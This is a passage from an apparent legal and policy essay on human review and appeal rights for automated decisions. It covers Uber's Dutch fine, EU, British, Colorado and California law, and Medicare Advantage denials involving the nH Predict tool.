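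The fine reflects the size of the company more than the number of drivers. The legal maximum is 4% of worldwide annual turnover, and Uber's turnover was about €44.5 billion in 2025. The trade publication PPC Land calculates that the authority could have fined Uber up to €1.78 billion and chose a little under half of that. Uber is also contesting two earlier Dutch fines, of €10 million and €290 million, that grew out of the same French complaint.

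None of this money goes to the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers get their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. A driver whom Uber's software wrongly blocked in 2018 may therefore still be waiting for payment eight years later.

### Whether a later appeal can cure the decision

Uber's statement mentions appeals as one of its safeguards. But Monique Verdier, deputy chair of the Dutch Data Protection Authority, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being" (quoted in Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation*).

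As the law stands, Verdier is mostly right. An appeal is a safeguard for automated decisions that fall under an exception, and it can't make a forbidden decision lawful. To rely on later review, Uber would have to show that its drivers had explicitly consented or that automatic blocking was necessary for its contracts with them. It might argue necessity for suspected fraud, since a driver who is cheating passengers may cheat several more before an employee reviews the case. The argument is very weak for low ratings, because a rating builds up over many trips and letting a driver keep her account for another week while someone reads the comments would do no serious harm.

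Whether or not it is lawful to rely on a later appeal, an appeal has one advantage over an earlier check. The person reviewing it has the driver's account of the closed road as well as Uber's records, whereas the employees in Kraków apparently saw only the records. Moving a careless check from after the decision to before it would formally meet Verdier's demand but would not help anyone.

A driver may never appeal if she doesn't know that software blocked her or that she can ask for a person to review the decision. In a survey that the Dutch authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention. Messages that describe the decision as final, like those sent to the four drivers in the Amsterdam case, must discourage many more from appealing.

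Before Uber permanently deactivates a driver, an employee should tell her what she is suspected of and hear her answer. This covers every case, as a prior check does, and also gives the employee the information that an appeal would bring in. If the case is urgent, the software can briefly block the driver's account until the two have spoken. The employee must also be able to overrule the software. Draft guidance from the Dutch authority in 2025 requires reviewers to have genuine authority to do so and to use it when they should.

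The law may soon move towards Uber's position. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. The new text would make clear that they may do so even if a human could have made the decision. Britain has already replaced its version of Article 22 with rules that allow most such decisions, subject to safeguards. If the EU follows, more people will reach a human only by appealing, so how quickly appeals are decided and what remedy they offer will matter much more than under a ban.

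### What an appeal is worth when income stops at once

Suppose a driver earns €600 a week through the app and pays €200 a week to lease her car (the numbers are invented). The software wrongly blocks her, and a reviewer takes two weeks to reverse the block. She loses €1,200 in earnings and still owes €400 for the car. If a successful appeal only restores her account, she does not recover the lost earnings.

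The German nurse who pays a disputed €600 tax bill is in a better position than a deactivated Uber driver. She can ask for a suspension, and if she wins, the tax office returns her money. A driver who is locked out for two weeks loses that income permanently unless someone compensates them, and they may need it for rent due within days.

Uber argued that most blocks were brief, which does limit the harm but also makes appeals less useful. If a wrong block lasts three days and costs the driver €300, a review that takes two weeks can't shorten it. In Shavell's terms, she can expect to gain almost nothing by appealing, so she won't, and Uber won't hear about the mistake.

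One answer is suspensive effect, which would let the driver keep working until the reviewer decides. That is attractive for low ratings and plainly wrong for a driver accused of assaulting a passenger. Suspected fraud lies somewhere between, and a little arithmetic shows what the choice depends on. Let *p* be the probability that the driver really is committing fraud, *F* the weekly harm if she is and stays active, and *I* the weekly income she loses if she is honest and the company blocks her. Blocking her during the investigation does less harm on average than waiting if

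*pF* > (1 − *p*)*I*, or *p* > *I* / (*F* + *I*).

If fraud costs €300 a week and an honest driver who is blocked loses €600, a block makes sense only when the company is more than two-thirds sure of the fraud. If the suspected harm is €5,400 a week, being 10% sure is enough.

Fraud loses Uber money and customers. When Uber blocks an honest driver, she loses her income, while Uber loses only its commission on her fares, and perhaps not even that if another driver takes the trip. Uber therefore has a reason to block drivers on much weaker suspicion than the formula recommends, and little reason to hurry the review.

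Back pay would correct this. If the company owed a wrongly blocked driver her average earnings for the period, it would also bear the loss on the right-hand side of the formula, and it would save money by reviewing her case sooner. However, she might drive for a competitor during the block and be paid twice for the same days. A rule could deduct what she earned elsewhere, but that needs paperwork, and a flat daily sum might be simpler. Either would make it worthwhile to appeal a three-day block.

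### Human review in the Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, settles much of what Article 22 leaves open. Its rules on algorithms cover people who work through digital platforms such as Uber, whether or not they are employees. For the most serious decisions, Article 10 settles when a human must be involved, because it requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. On its face, this covers a brief block for suspected fraud as well as a permanent one, so a platform would no longer be able to rely on Article 22's exception for contracts.

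Article 11 then provides for review, and it applies to decisions that software has merely supported as well as those it has taken. This closes the gap that Metikoš found in the Amsterdam judgments, since a platform can't avoid giving reasons by involving an employee. The procedure has these parts:

- Reasons. The platform must give the worker a written statement of reasons for restricting, suspending or ending her account, at the latest on the day the decision takes effect. She can also discuss the facts with a contact person who has the competence, training and authority for the job.
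- Deadline. The worker, or a representative acting for her, can ask the platform to review the decision. The platform must send a precise and reasoned written reply within two weeks of receiving the request.
- Remedy. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it promptly. If it can't, it must offer adequate compensation for the damage.
- Feedback. The platform must take steps to avoid such decisions in future, which can include changing the software or no longer using it.

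The duty to prevent repeated errors is unusual and valuable. A platform that finds its software is mistaking road closures for fraud must act to keep the software from repeating the error, whereas a German tax official who grants an objection changes only one assessment. The duty will be difficult to enforce if only the platform knows why the appeal succeeded.

The platform still reviews its own decision, and Article 11 doesn't require it to restore the account while it considers the request. The driver with the leased car could therefore still lose €1,200 in the time allowed for a reply. Whether she gets it back depends on what counts as correcting the decision. The platform might argue that reactivating her account is enough. She could answer that reactivation doesn't make up for two weeks of lost work, so the platform owes her compensation. Her reading seems better, because the Directive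 ties compensation to damage that correction can't undo, but a court may have to decide.

Article 11 also excludes workers who count as "business users" under an earlier EU regulation on online platforms, which has its own complaints procedure. Some self-employed people may fall into that group, so platforms and drivers are likely to dispute who belongs in it.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. In late August, IO+ described this work as still under way. A directive binds governments, so a worker generally can't enforce it against a private company until her country has passed a law. Until then, a driver has to rely on the GDPR and existing national law.

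## Human review on request in British and Colorado law

Since 5 February 2026, British employers have been allowed to let software alone reject most job applicants, as long as a rejected applicant can ask for a person to review the decision. Colorado has passed a similar law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Dutch authority told Uber that a person should have looked at each case before the decision was made. The British and Colorado laws don't require this, so an applicant's protection depends on the quality of the later review.

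Suppose a company wants a payroll clerk with at least twelve months' experience. One applicant has fourteen months, four as a payroll assistant at an accountancy firm and ten at a builder's office, where she ran the payroll under the title "office assistant". The software counts experience by job title, so it credits her with only four months and rejects her.

### What British law now allows

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, Britain's version of the EU regulation, with four new articles, 22A to 22D. The lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The new articles don't apply to decisions made before 5 February.

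Article 22A keeps the old scope but specifies that a decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. An employer no longer needs one of the old exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation or consent, and can use almost any legal basis for handling personal data, including its legitimate interest in filling a vacancy quickly.

Article 22B keeps two restrictions. An organisation may not let software alone make a decision based on sensitive data unless the person has explicitly consented, or unless the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and there is also a substantial public interest. An organisation also may not leave a significant decision to software alone if it relies on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal basis that covers purposes such as preventing crime.

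Article 22C keeps the old safeguards of human intervention and a chance to comment on and contest the decision. It also requires the organisation to give the person information about the decision. Like Article 22, it sets no standard of review and doesn't require the organisation to suspend the decision during the review.

Under Article 22D, ministers can, with Parliament's approval, add safeguards, set deadlines, and declare whether a particular practice counts as meaningful human involvement. The last power could matter more than the safeguards, because if a minister declared that a recruiter who skims a ranked list is meaningfully involved, everyone on the list would lose the right to a review.

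Police and other law enforcement bodies follow a separate version of these rules. They may withhold the safeguards for listed reasons, for example if telling a suspect about a decision would obstruct an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision themselves as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The suspect gets a review without asking for one, but she can't contribute to it if she doesn't know about the decision.

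### Human involvement and human intervention

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new articles in March 2026. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) uses "human involvement" for a person's part in making the decision and "human intervention" for a review that someone requests afterwards. The safeguards apply only if a decision had no meaningful human involvement. If a recruiter meaningfully took part in rejecting the payroll applicant, the decision wasn't solely automated, and Article 22C gives her no right to have another person review it.

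A rejected applicant can't tell from the letter how carefully the recruiter read her application. The employer is the first to judge whether its own staff were meaningfully involved, and if it thinks they were, Article 22C doesn't require it to tell her anything. Metikoš criticised this gap in the Amsterdam judgments on Uber.

If the safeguards do apply, the ICO expects the employer to explain its decision about the payroll applicant, including the factors behind it, rather than just repeat its general privacy notice. For an automated loan decision, the guidance suggests telling the person which data the system used, what period they covered and which risk factors it found. A similar explanation would show the payroll applicant that the software had counted only four months. When it sends the rejection, the employer should also explain how to challenge the decision.

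The reviewer must be able to change the decision. The ICO also says that she should:

- see all the relevant data and original facts that the system used;
- consider any new evidence from the person affected;
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's outputs, limitations and risks, including bias.

The employer should record how the reviewer assessed the case. It must respond within one month of the request, or within three months if the request is complex or the person has made several requests.

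Most of this expertise is about the system. The guidance also recommends "someone suitably qualified", which could include a person who knows payroll work, but it doesn't require the reviewer to know the job. A reviewer could therefore understand how the software scores applications without knowing that the office assistant in a small firm often runs the payroll.

Spot checks by the employer don't satisfy the duty, because the right belongs to the person who asks for a review. The ICO also wants organisations to consider whether the software has a fault if reviewers regularly change its decisions on appeal.

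### How Colorado defines meaningful human review

Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, never took effect. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination and to assess the impact of their systems. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the AI industry and the White House objected to the law's breadth, and in April 2026 the US Justice Department joined the AI company xAI's lawsuit against it. Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026.

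Colorado's replacement law drops the impact assessments and the duty of care. Kaminski and Urban argued for a right to contest decisions in addition to rules for whole systems, but Colorado now relies much more on the individual right.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It applies if the software's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The payroll applicant can request a review even if a recruiter read her application and made the final decision, as long as the software's score made a difference.

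The Act defines "meaningful human review" by five elements:

- *Authority.* The company chooses the reviewer, who must have the power to approve, modify or override the decision.
- *Primary evidence.* She must consider "relevant, available primary evidence". For the payroll applicant, this would presumably include her application and a letter from the builder, as well as the score.
- *Training.* The reviewer must have training in how to conduct the review. The Act doesn't require expertise in the subject of the decision, as some health insurance rules do.
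- *No defaulting to the output.* She may not simply go along with the software.
- *Information about the system.* She must have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it. She need not see source code, model weights or other trade secrets.

The ban on defaulting is aimed at automation bias, but it is hard to enforce. A reviewer who agrees with the software in 95% of cases may be deferring to it, or the software may be right in 95% of the cases she sees. A company could find out by adding a few files with known mistakes to her caseload and counting how many she catches, but the Act doesn't require this.

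The information requirement would have helped only partly in the Houston case. A reviewer who knows the principal factors can notice that the software ignored something important, but she can't recalculate the score without the formula and the data. The payroll applicant doesn't need a recalculation, because anyone who learns that the software relied on job titles can see what went wrong.

### The limits of the Colorado right

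Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the company must send the person a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role in it. It must also explain her rights and how to find out more, including the software's name and version and the types and sources of data it used. Unlike the 2024 law, the Act doesn't expressly require the notice to give the principal reasons for the decision.

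She can have factual errors in her data corrected, but the right to correction excludes "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". If the software had misread the date she started at the builder's office, she could have the date corrected. But her problem is that the software didn't classify her work there as payroll experience. The employer could call this an opinion, and she would then have to ask for human review to challenge it.

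The company has to offer that review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Littler, an employment law firm, writes that automation may not be worth the cost if an employer must set up a review process, in which case the employer may reasonably argue that review isn't commercially reasonable. Under this reading, an employer would be excused from offering review because its software saves too little to pay for correcting its mistakes, but that is a better reason not to use the software than to deny review.

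The cost of reviews depends mainly on how many people ask for them. Suppose software screens 2,000 applications that would each have taken a recruiter five minutes (the numbers are invented). The employer saves about 167 hours. If the software rejects 1,900 people and 5% of them request a half-hour review, the reviews take 47.5 hours, less than a third of the time saved. If half of them ask, the reviews take 475 hours. An employer could make a serious argument about cost in the second case, but it can hardly know how many people will ask until it has offered reviews for a while.

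The Act covers health care and insurance, but it exempts most decisions by hospitals, health insurers and other organisations subject to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. These organisations' employment decisions remain covered. If they use software to decide whether patients qualify for financial assistance, they must also tell those patients how to request a review, where one applies. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate rules on algorithms count as complying with the Act in their insurance business. Schools can use their existing complaint procedures. The Act also excludes content moderation and technologies used for fraud prevention.

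For work, the Act covers only jobs that create or may create an employer-employee relationship. A driver who works for a platform as an independent contractor would probably have no right to a review under it.

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. An applicant whose request the company ignores can complain to his office but can't sue under the Act, although she keeps any rights under other laws, such as those against discrimination. Until 2030, if the attorney general thinks the company can fix the violation, he must normally give it 60 days to do so before going to court, unless the violation is knowing or repeated. Legislators gave his department $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming that the Act would require an extra 0.4 of a full-time post. With so little extra staff, the department is unlikely to pursue many complaints that each concern a single job application.

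### The draft rules of August and October 2026

The Act requires the attorney general to adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. His department, the Colorado Department of Law, published its first draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), on 11 August. That draft would have made the review much stronger.

Most importantly, the draft added the missing requirement for expertise. The reviewer would need an understanding of the subject that matches the nature and harm of the decision. The draft based this on the duty to consider primary evidence, since someone who doesn't understand the evidence can't really consider it. This reading of the Act is sensible and flexible. A payroll manager could review the applicant's case in a few minutes, while a decision with worse consequences would need someone with deeper knowledge.

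Whenever feasible, the reviewer would also be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. The company would have to protect her from retaliation and keep senior managers from steering her. She couldn't use automated decision software to help with the review. The company would have to complete the review within 45 days, give reasons specific to the evidence and, "where possible", suspend the decision in the meantime.

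Under the August draft, a company that claimed a review wasn't commercially reasonable would also have to prove it with specific evidence, taking into account the harm, the company's size, the cost of the review and the availability of qualified reviewers. If the decision was a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as housing, the rules would presume that review was reasonable. It is unclear whether a lost chance of a job would qualify.

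One of the draft's examples is much weaker. A shop's software refuses a customer a store credit card. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, and does not have to substantively review the underlying evidence. This is hard to reconcile with the Act, under which a reviewer considers relevant, available primary evidence.

The payroll applicant would also fail under this approach, because the software that rejected her worked as its designers intended. But the draft provides for a different review if the software lacked important information, and the reviewer would probably consider new evidence then. She would need to explain in her request that her job title hid what she did, so her success would depend on whether she had guessed why the software rejected her.

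The department published a revised draft on 6 October. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, acknowledged some improvements but thought the draft's rule on human review still went further than the Act. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, also objected to the presumption that software influenced a decision if its output concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it and it matched the outcome. Crenshaw argued that this penalises accuracy, because a careful recruiter and a good program will often reach the same conclusion independently.

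Agreement doesn't prove influence, but the company can rebut the presumption by showing that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial information. A recruiter who did read the application therefore mainly needs to keep notes. If the company has no such evidence, it must notify the applicant and consider a review, which seems a modest burden.

Companies also wanted more time. At a hearing on 26 October, business groups raised concerns about the short deadline and possible conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The attorney general had already offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, but Crenshaw pointed out that this offer doesn't bind the attorney general. The privacy group EPIC, by contrast, told the hearing that many of the draft rules would let companies continue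 to avoid responsibility for harm.

### Reasons that tell people what to challenge

The payroll applicant can't write a useful request unless she knows what the software got wrong. Her numbers come from an example in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a summary of comments that the master's student Kerry Thornhill filed on the October draft. If an employer tells an applicant only that it considered "employment information", she has nothing to investigate. If it tells her that it recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can question the record, how the employer applied the requirement, or its conclusion.

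The August draft had gone some way towards this by requiring the notice to give the principal reasons "with specificity", which restored by rule an express requirement of the 2024 law. But it accepted "credit score and length of employment" as specific enough. A notice that gave the payroll applicant's "length of relevant experience" as the reason would probably have met that standard, and she might have concluded that fourteen months wasn't enough.

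She could then have requested her data. The August draft entitled her to every piece of personal data used in the decision, including her final score, so the four months should have appeared in the response. This answers part of Thornhill's criticism, but she would have had to make a second request and wait up to 45 more days. The October draft kept the right to see the score. Crenshaw wants companies to disclose only the categories of data behind the score, since people might use scores to work out how a model operates. That worry is reasonable for fraud detection but weak for a requirement of twelve months' experience, which the employer could have printed in the job advertisement.

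### The rejected applicant under both laws

The main differences for the payroll applicant are as follows. Some of them depend on drafts that regulators may still change.

| | Britain | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| When she can ask for review | No person was meaningfully involved in rejecting her | The software materially influenced the rejection, even if a recruiter made it |
| What the employer tells her | The factors in her own case, under the ICO's draft guidance | The decision and the software's role, within 30 days; the August draft added the principal reasons |
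| What the reviewer must know | How the system works and where it fails | How to conduct the review, and the system's main factors and limits; the August draft added the subject |
| Time for the review | One month, or three in complex cases | 45 days under the August draft |
| If the employer refuses | She can complain to the ICO or sue | She can complain to the attorney general |

In Britain, she should learn about the four months when she receives the rejection. She can reply the same day with a letter from the builder, and if the reviewer accepts it, she could be under consideration again within a month.

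In Colorado, the notice may take 30 days and the review another 45, for a total of 75. If the applicant first requests her data and the company takes the full 45 days to send them, the total rises to 120 days. The company may have filled the job long before then. The August draft would have suspended the rejection "where possible", which might mean keeping the vacancy open, but an employer could easily reply that it needed a payroll clerk at once.

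Neither law entitles a rejected applicant to the job or to an interview, even if the reviewer finds the software was wrong. She has little to gain from an appeal that ends after the company has hired someone else. An employer could make the appeal worthwhile by sending reasons with the rejection and allowing a week for replies before it invites anyone to interview. A review would then put little burden on the employer, because it wouldn't have to undo anything.

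If a recruiter had looked at her application and deferred heavily to the score, Colorado's law would serve her better. The British employer might say the recruiter was meaningfully involved, and she would have to persuade the ICO or a court that he wasn't. In Colorado, she would only need to show that the score affected the outcome, and the October draft would presume that it did unless the employer rebutted the presumption.

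### California's opt-out, appeal and hiring exception

California's regulations on automated decisions, part of the state's consumer privacy law, also take effect on 1 January 2027. They apply only to businesses that are large, such as those with more than about $28 million in annual revenue, or that handle a lot of personal data. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*, a comparison for an association of privacy professionals, that the regulations cover only software that substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply to a business if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

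A covered business must normally let people opt out of the automated decision and have it made another way. It need not do so if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result. Most businesses will presumably choose to offer appeals, since fewer people are likely to request a review after an unfavourable decision than to tick a box at the start.

The payroll applicant might get neither, because California exempts software that a business uses in hiring or admission decisions solely to assess a person's ability to perform, provided that the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The employer would say that it uses its software only to assess ability. The applicant could answer that a program that misclassifies a payroll clerk as an inexperienced office assistant doesn't work for its purpose, but one error wouldn't prove it, and she has no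 way of finding others.

SB 947, a 2026 California bill, would require an employer to have a person corroborate the software's output before dismissing a worker, so the worker would still be earning while that person checked the facts.

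## Denials of care in Medicare Advantage and the specialist reviewer

The rules for Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of America's public health insurance for older people, require a reviewer to understand the medicine, whereas British and Colorado law mainly require her to understand the software. A plan may refuse care as medically unnecessary only after a physician or similar professional with suitable expertise has reviewed the request. If the patient appeals, a different physician must decide. Plans reverse about four-fifths of the denials that are appealed, but patients and their doctors appeal only about one denial in nine.

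More than half of people on Medicare are in a Medicare Advantage plan, in which the government pays a private insurer to provide their benefits. Nearly all members of these plans need prior authorisation for some services, usually expensive ones such as hospital stays and chemotherapy. The doctor has to ask the plan before treating the patient, and the plan checks whether the treatment is medically necessary. Since 2024, plans have had to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria when they check.

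Suppose an 81-year-old widow breaks her hip. Her surgeon wants her to spend three weeks in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. An algorithm finds that similar patients usually go home after 14 days, but she lives alone up two flights of stairs.

### nH Predict and the Lokken lawsuit

The best-known tool of this kind is nH Predict. It belongs to naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group that manages care after hospital stays for plans run by UnitedHealth and some of its competitors. The tool compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates how long she will stay, how much therapy she will need and where she will go afterwards.

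In November 2023, members of UnitedHealth's plans and the families of deceased members filed *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. They allege that the company used nH Predict in place of physicians, disregarded the recommendations of patients' own doctors, and threatened to fire employees who didn't follow the tool's estimates. Some of the patients paid for their care themselves and others went without. The plaintiffs allege that the denials worsened injuries and caused deaths.

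UnitedHealth Group describes a different process in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). By its account, about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but can't deny it. A coordinator who is unsure refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on nH Predict. New medical directors train for eight to twelve weeks, partly under physicians who specialise in reviewing requests for one type of facility. The coordinators use nH Predict to plan for the patient's return home, for example by arranging a home carer in time.

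If this is accurate, none of the denials is an automated decision, because a physician has weighed each case. The tool could still influence the result, because coordinators also use it to help decide when to review a stay, although the company says they make the final choice using clinical judgment. If nH Predict estimates 14 days for the widow, her coordinator may ask around day 14 whether she still needs the facility, and may refer her case to a medical director a week before her surgeon expected her to leave.

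The lawsuit is now mainly about who made the decisions rather than whether they were right. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides state law on the same subject. The two contract claims survived because UnitedHealth's insurance documents had promised that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make the decisions, and a court can check whether the company kept that promise without deciding how much care each patient needed. The Quebec court took a similar approach in Osman's case.

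The *Order* (2026) issued in March by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota requires UnitedHealth to disclose how nH Predict works, what the company hoped to gain from it and whether it was designed to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth must also hand over what its AI Review Board wrote about the tool, and records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations. It may withhold the source code, data, rules and medical guidelines behind the tool.

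The patients' lawyers therefore can't recalculate a prediction, just as the Houston teachers couldn't recalculate a score. That matters less here, because a bonus scheme or a warning letter would be better evidence than the code if the question is whether doctors followed the tool.

No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true, though some of the disputed denials date from 2022. In August 2026 the parties were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence, based on the doctrine that courts may not second-guess rates a regulator has accepted. *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) objects that the company could have raised it months earlier. Under the magistrate judge's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of everyone affected, and the case is expected to be ready for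 trial in about December 2027.

### The ladder of review

A patient whose plan refuses to authorise care can go through up to five stages of appeal:

1. The plan reconsiders its own decision.
2. If the plan upholds any part of the denial, it must forward the case to an independent review entity, a contractor that Medicare pays.
3. An administrative law judge, who works for the federal health department but not for Medicare, can hold a hearing.
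4. The Medicare Appeals Council can review the judge's decision.
5. A federal court can review the Council's.

The first four reviewers can consider the medical question afresh, but the court accepts findings of fact that substantial evidence supports. A dispute must be worth a minimum amount of money to reach the judge, and a larger amount to reach the court.

The automatic step from the first stage to the second is unusual, because in most of the designs described so far, a person who loses the internal review has to start the external one herself. Here the widow needs to appeal only once to get an answer from someone her insurer doesn't employ. However, the rule doesn't help people who never make the first appeal.

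The appeal route is different if a plan approves a stay and later decides to end it. According to Tunheim's ruling, the patient first appeals to a Quality Improvement Organization, an independent body, and can ask it to reconsider before the case goes to the judge and the Council. She has to decide whether to appeal quickly and with little information. In UnitedHealth's own account of the rules, every patient gets a notice that coverage is ending, but only those who appeal get a detailed explanation.

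She faces a more serious problem while she waits for the decision. If she stays in the facility after coverage ends and then loses the appeal, she owes the bill. If she goes home and falls on the stairs, winning the appeal won't undo the injury. Tunheim concluded from such risks that the plaintiffs had alleged irreparable harm, meaning harm that later payment of the benefits could not repair. In an earlier case, the same court had found no such harm because the benefits continued during the appeal.

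Patients normally have to finish the administrative stages before they can sue, and none of the Lokken plaintiffs had. Tunheim excused them, partly because of two alleged practices that he had to assume were real at this point in the lawsuit. The plaintiffs said that whenever a patient won an appeal, UnitedHealth promptly issued another denial, so the patient had to start again. They also said that if an appeal neared the last administrative stage, the company paid the claim, which ended the case before it could reach a court.

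Neither allegation concerns the quality of the reviewers. Even if a physician decided every appeal correctly, the widow would still spend her recovery writing letters to contest denials. A new denial a few days after a successful appeal can be legitimate, since a patient who needed daily therapy last week may not need it now. But a plan could at least be required to show what has changed in the patient's condition since the reviewer ruled in the patient's favour.

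### What the reviewing physician has to know

Before a Medicare Advantage plan denies a request as medically unnecessary, 42 CFR 422.566 requires a review by "a physician or other appropriate health care professional" with expertise in the field appropriate for the service, including knowledge of Medicare's coverage criteria. On appeal, 42 CFR 422.590 requires a decision by a physician with "expertise in the field of medicine that is appropriate for the services at issue". Nobody who took part in the first decision may review the appeal.

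Employer health plans follow an older rule, 29 CFR 2560.503-1. A representative of the plan decides the appeal, but must consult a health professional with appropriate training and experience in the field if the appeal depends on a medical judgment. The specialist only advises, whereas in Medicare Advantage a physician decides. The employer rule is stricter in other respects. The review may not "afford deference" to the first decision, and the rule excludes subordinates of the people who made or advised on that decision, so a junior doctor whose boss signed the denial could not be the consultant.

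Requiring expertise guards against a reviewer who can only compare a file with a checklist. A claims clerk may see that the widow's wound has healed and that most patients go home at this point, but a doctor who treats older people would ask whether she can climb two flights of stairs and who will help her if she can't.

The Medicare rules require the reviewer to have "appropriate" expertise, but not always the same specialty as the treating physician. This is sensible up to a point, since a plan can't keep an expert in every rare disease, and a good general physician can judge most nursing home stays. But it also allows a plan to choose the wrong kind of doctor. If the dispute is about whether an 81-year-old with a broken hip can live alone, a rehabilitation physician or physical therapist is a better judge than an orthopaedic surgeon, who may know more about the bone than about how the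 patient will manage at home.

Requiring a new reviewer guards against people defending their own decisions. This works less well if the second physician has the same employer, the same guidelines and the first physician's notes in front of her. Both physicians may be conscientious and still make the same mistake. Their pay could matter too, which is why the records UnitedHealth must disclose are important. A medical director of any specialty has a reason to stick to a target if she is rated on how closely her patients' stays match it.

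Neither requirement ensures that the physician spends any time on the case. The regulations don't set a minimum, and she doesn't have to speak to the patient or the treating doctor. Experiments have shown that physicians, too, can follow a wrong suggestion from software, so expertise doesn't remove automation bias.

The Medicare rules also don't require the physician to know anything about the algorithm. She usually doesn't need to in a single case, because she can find out about the stairs and approve a third week without knowing why nH Predict estimated two. But if the tool underestimated the stays of everyone who lives alone, good physicians would correct the cases that patients appealed, one at a time, and it might take a statistician to notice that the errors all had the same cause.

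### How many denials patients appeal and overturn

KFF, a health policy research organisation, collects the figures that insurers report to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), plans made 52.8 million decisions in 2024 and fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials (about 470,000), and the plans fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those.

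Multiplying the two rates shows that appeals reversed 9.3% of all denials, or about 380,000. More than 3.6 million denials stood because nobody appealed them.

The rates vary greatly by type of care. The Inspector General of the federal health department examined requests that 19 insurers received in June 2024 for care after a hospital stay. The table combines those results with KFF's. The last column is again the appeal rate times the reversal rate.

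| Type of request | Denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of all denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Medicare Advantage services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 27.6% | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% |

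Patients who appeal a denial of skilled nursing care are far more likely to win than those who appeal a denial of care in a long-term care hospital, but appeals reverse a similar share of all denials for both types of care. Differences between insurers can be larger. Patients insured by Kaiser, which runs its own hospitals, appealed only 1.6% of denials in 2024 and won 51% of those appeals, so fewer than 1% of denials were reversed. Patients insured by CVS Health appealed 19.9% of denials.

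The figures for 2025 are less complete. Under a new rule, insurers had to post some of their results on their websites by March 2026. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) finds that the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard, non-urgent requests and reversed 67% of the denials that patients appealed. These numbers cover fewer insurers and leave out urgent requests, so they don't prove that the reversal rate fell from 80.7%. Insurers also don't have to publish counts or an appeal rate, so the figures don't show how many denials were overturned on appeal, or whether an insurer with a reversal rate of 0% received any appeals at all.

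### Why plans reverse so many denials

HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), which covers skilled nursing facilities, interprets the 95% reversal rate to mean that plans initially denied some patients medically necessary care. It also raises concerns about the patients who didn't appeal. The contractor naviHealth handled half of all requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that reviewed requests themselves. Insurers overturned 97% of naviHealth's appealed denials.

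The first request may also have lacked documents. If the hospital's form mentions a broken hip but leaves out the stairs, the plan may reasonably refuse, and the second physician may reasonably approve once the surgeon has explained. KFF accepts that missing paperwork could account for some reversals. The patient waits either way, but in these cases the remedy would be a better form or a phone call before the denial.

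Strong cases may also be more likely to reach an appeal, as in Shavell's model. A doctor who has time to appeal only two denials out of ten will presumably pick the two she expects to win. The table only partly supports this. Patients seeking admission to long-term care hospitals appealed more often and won less often than skilled nursing patients, as expected if the strongest cases are appealed first. But skilled nursing patients appealed more often than Medicare Advantage patients in general and still won more often.

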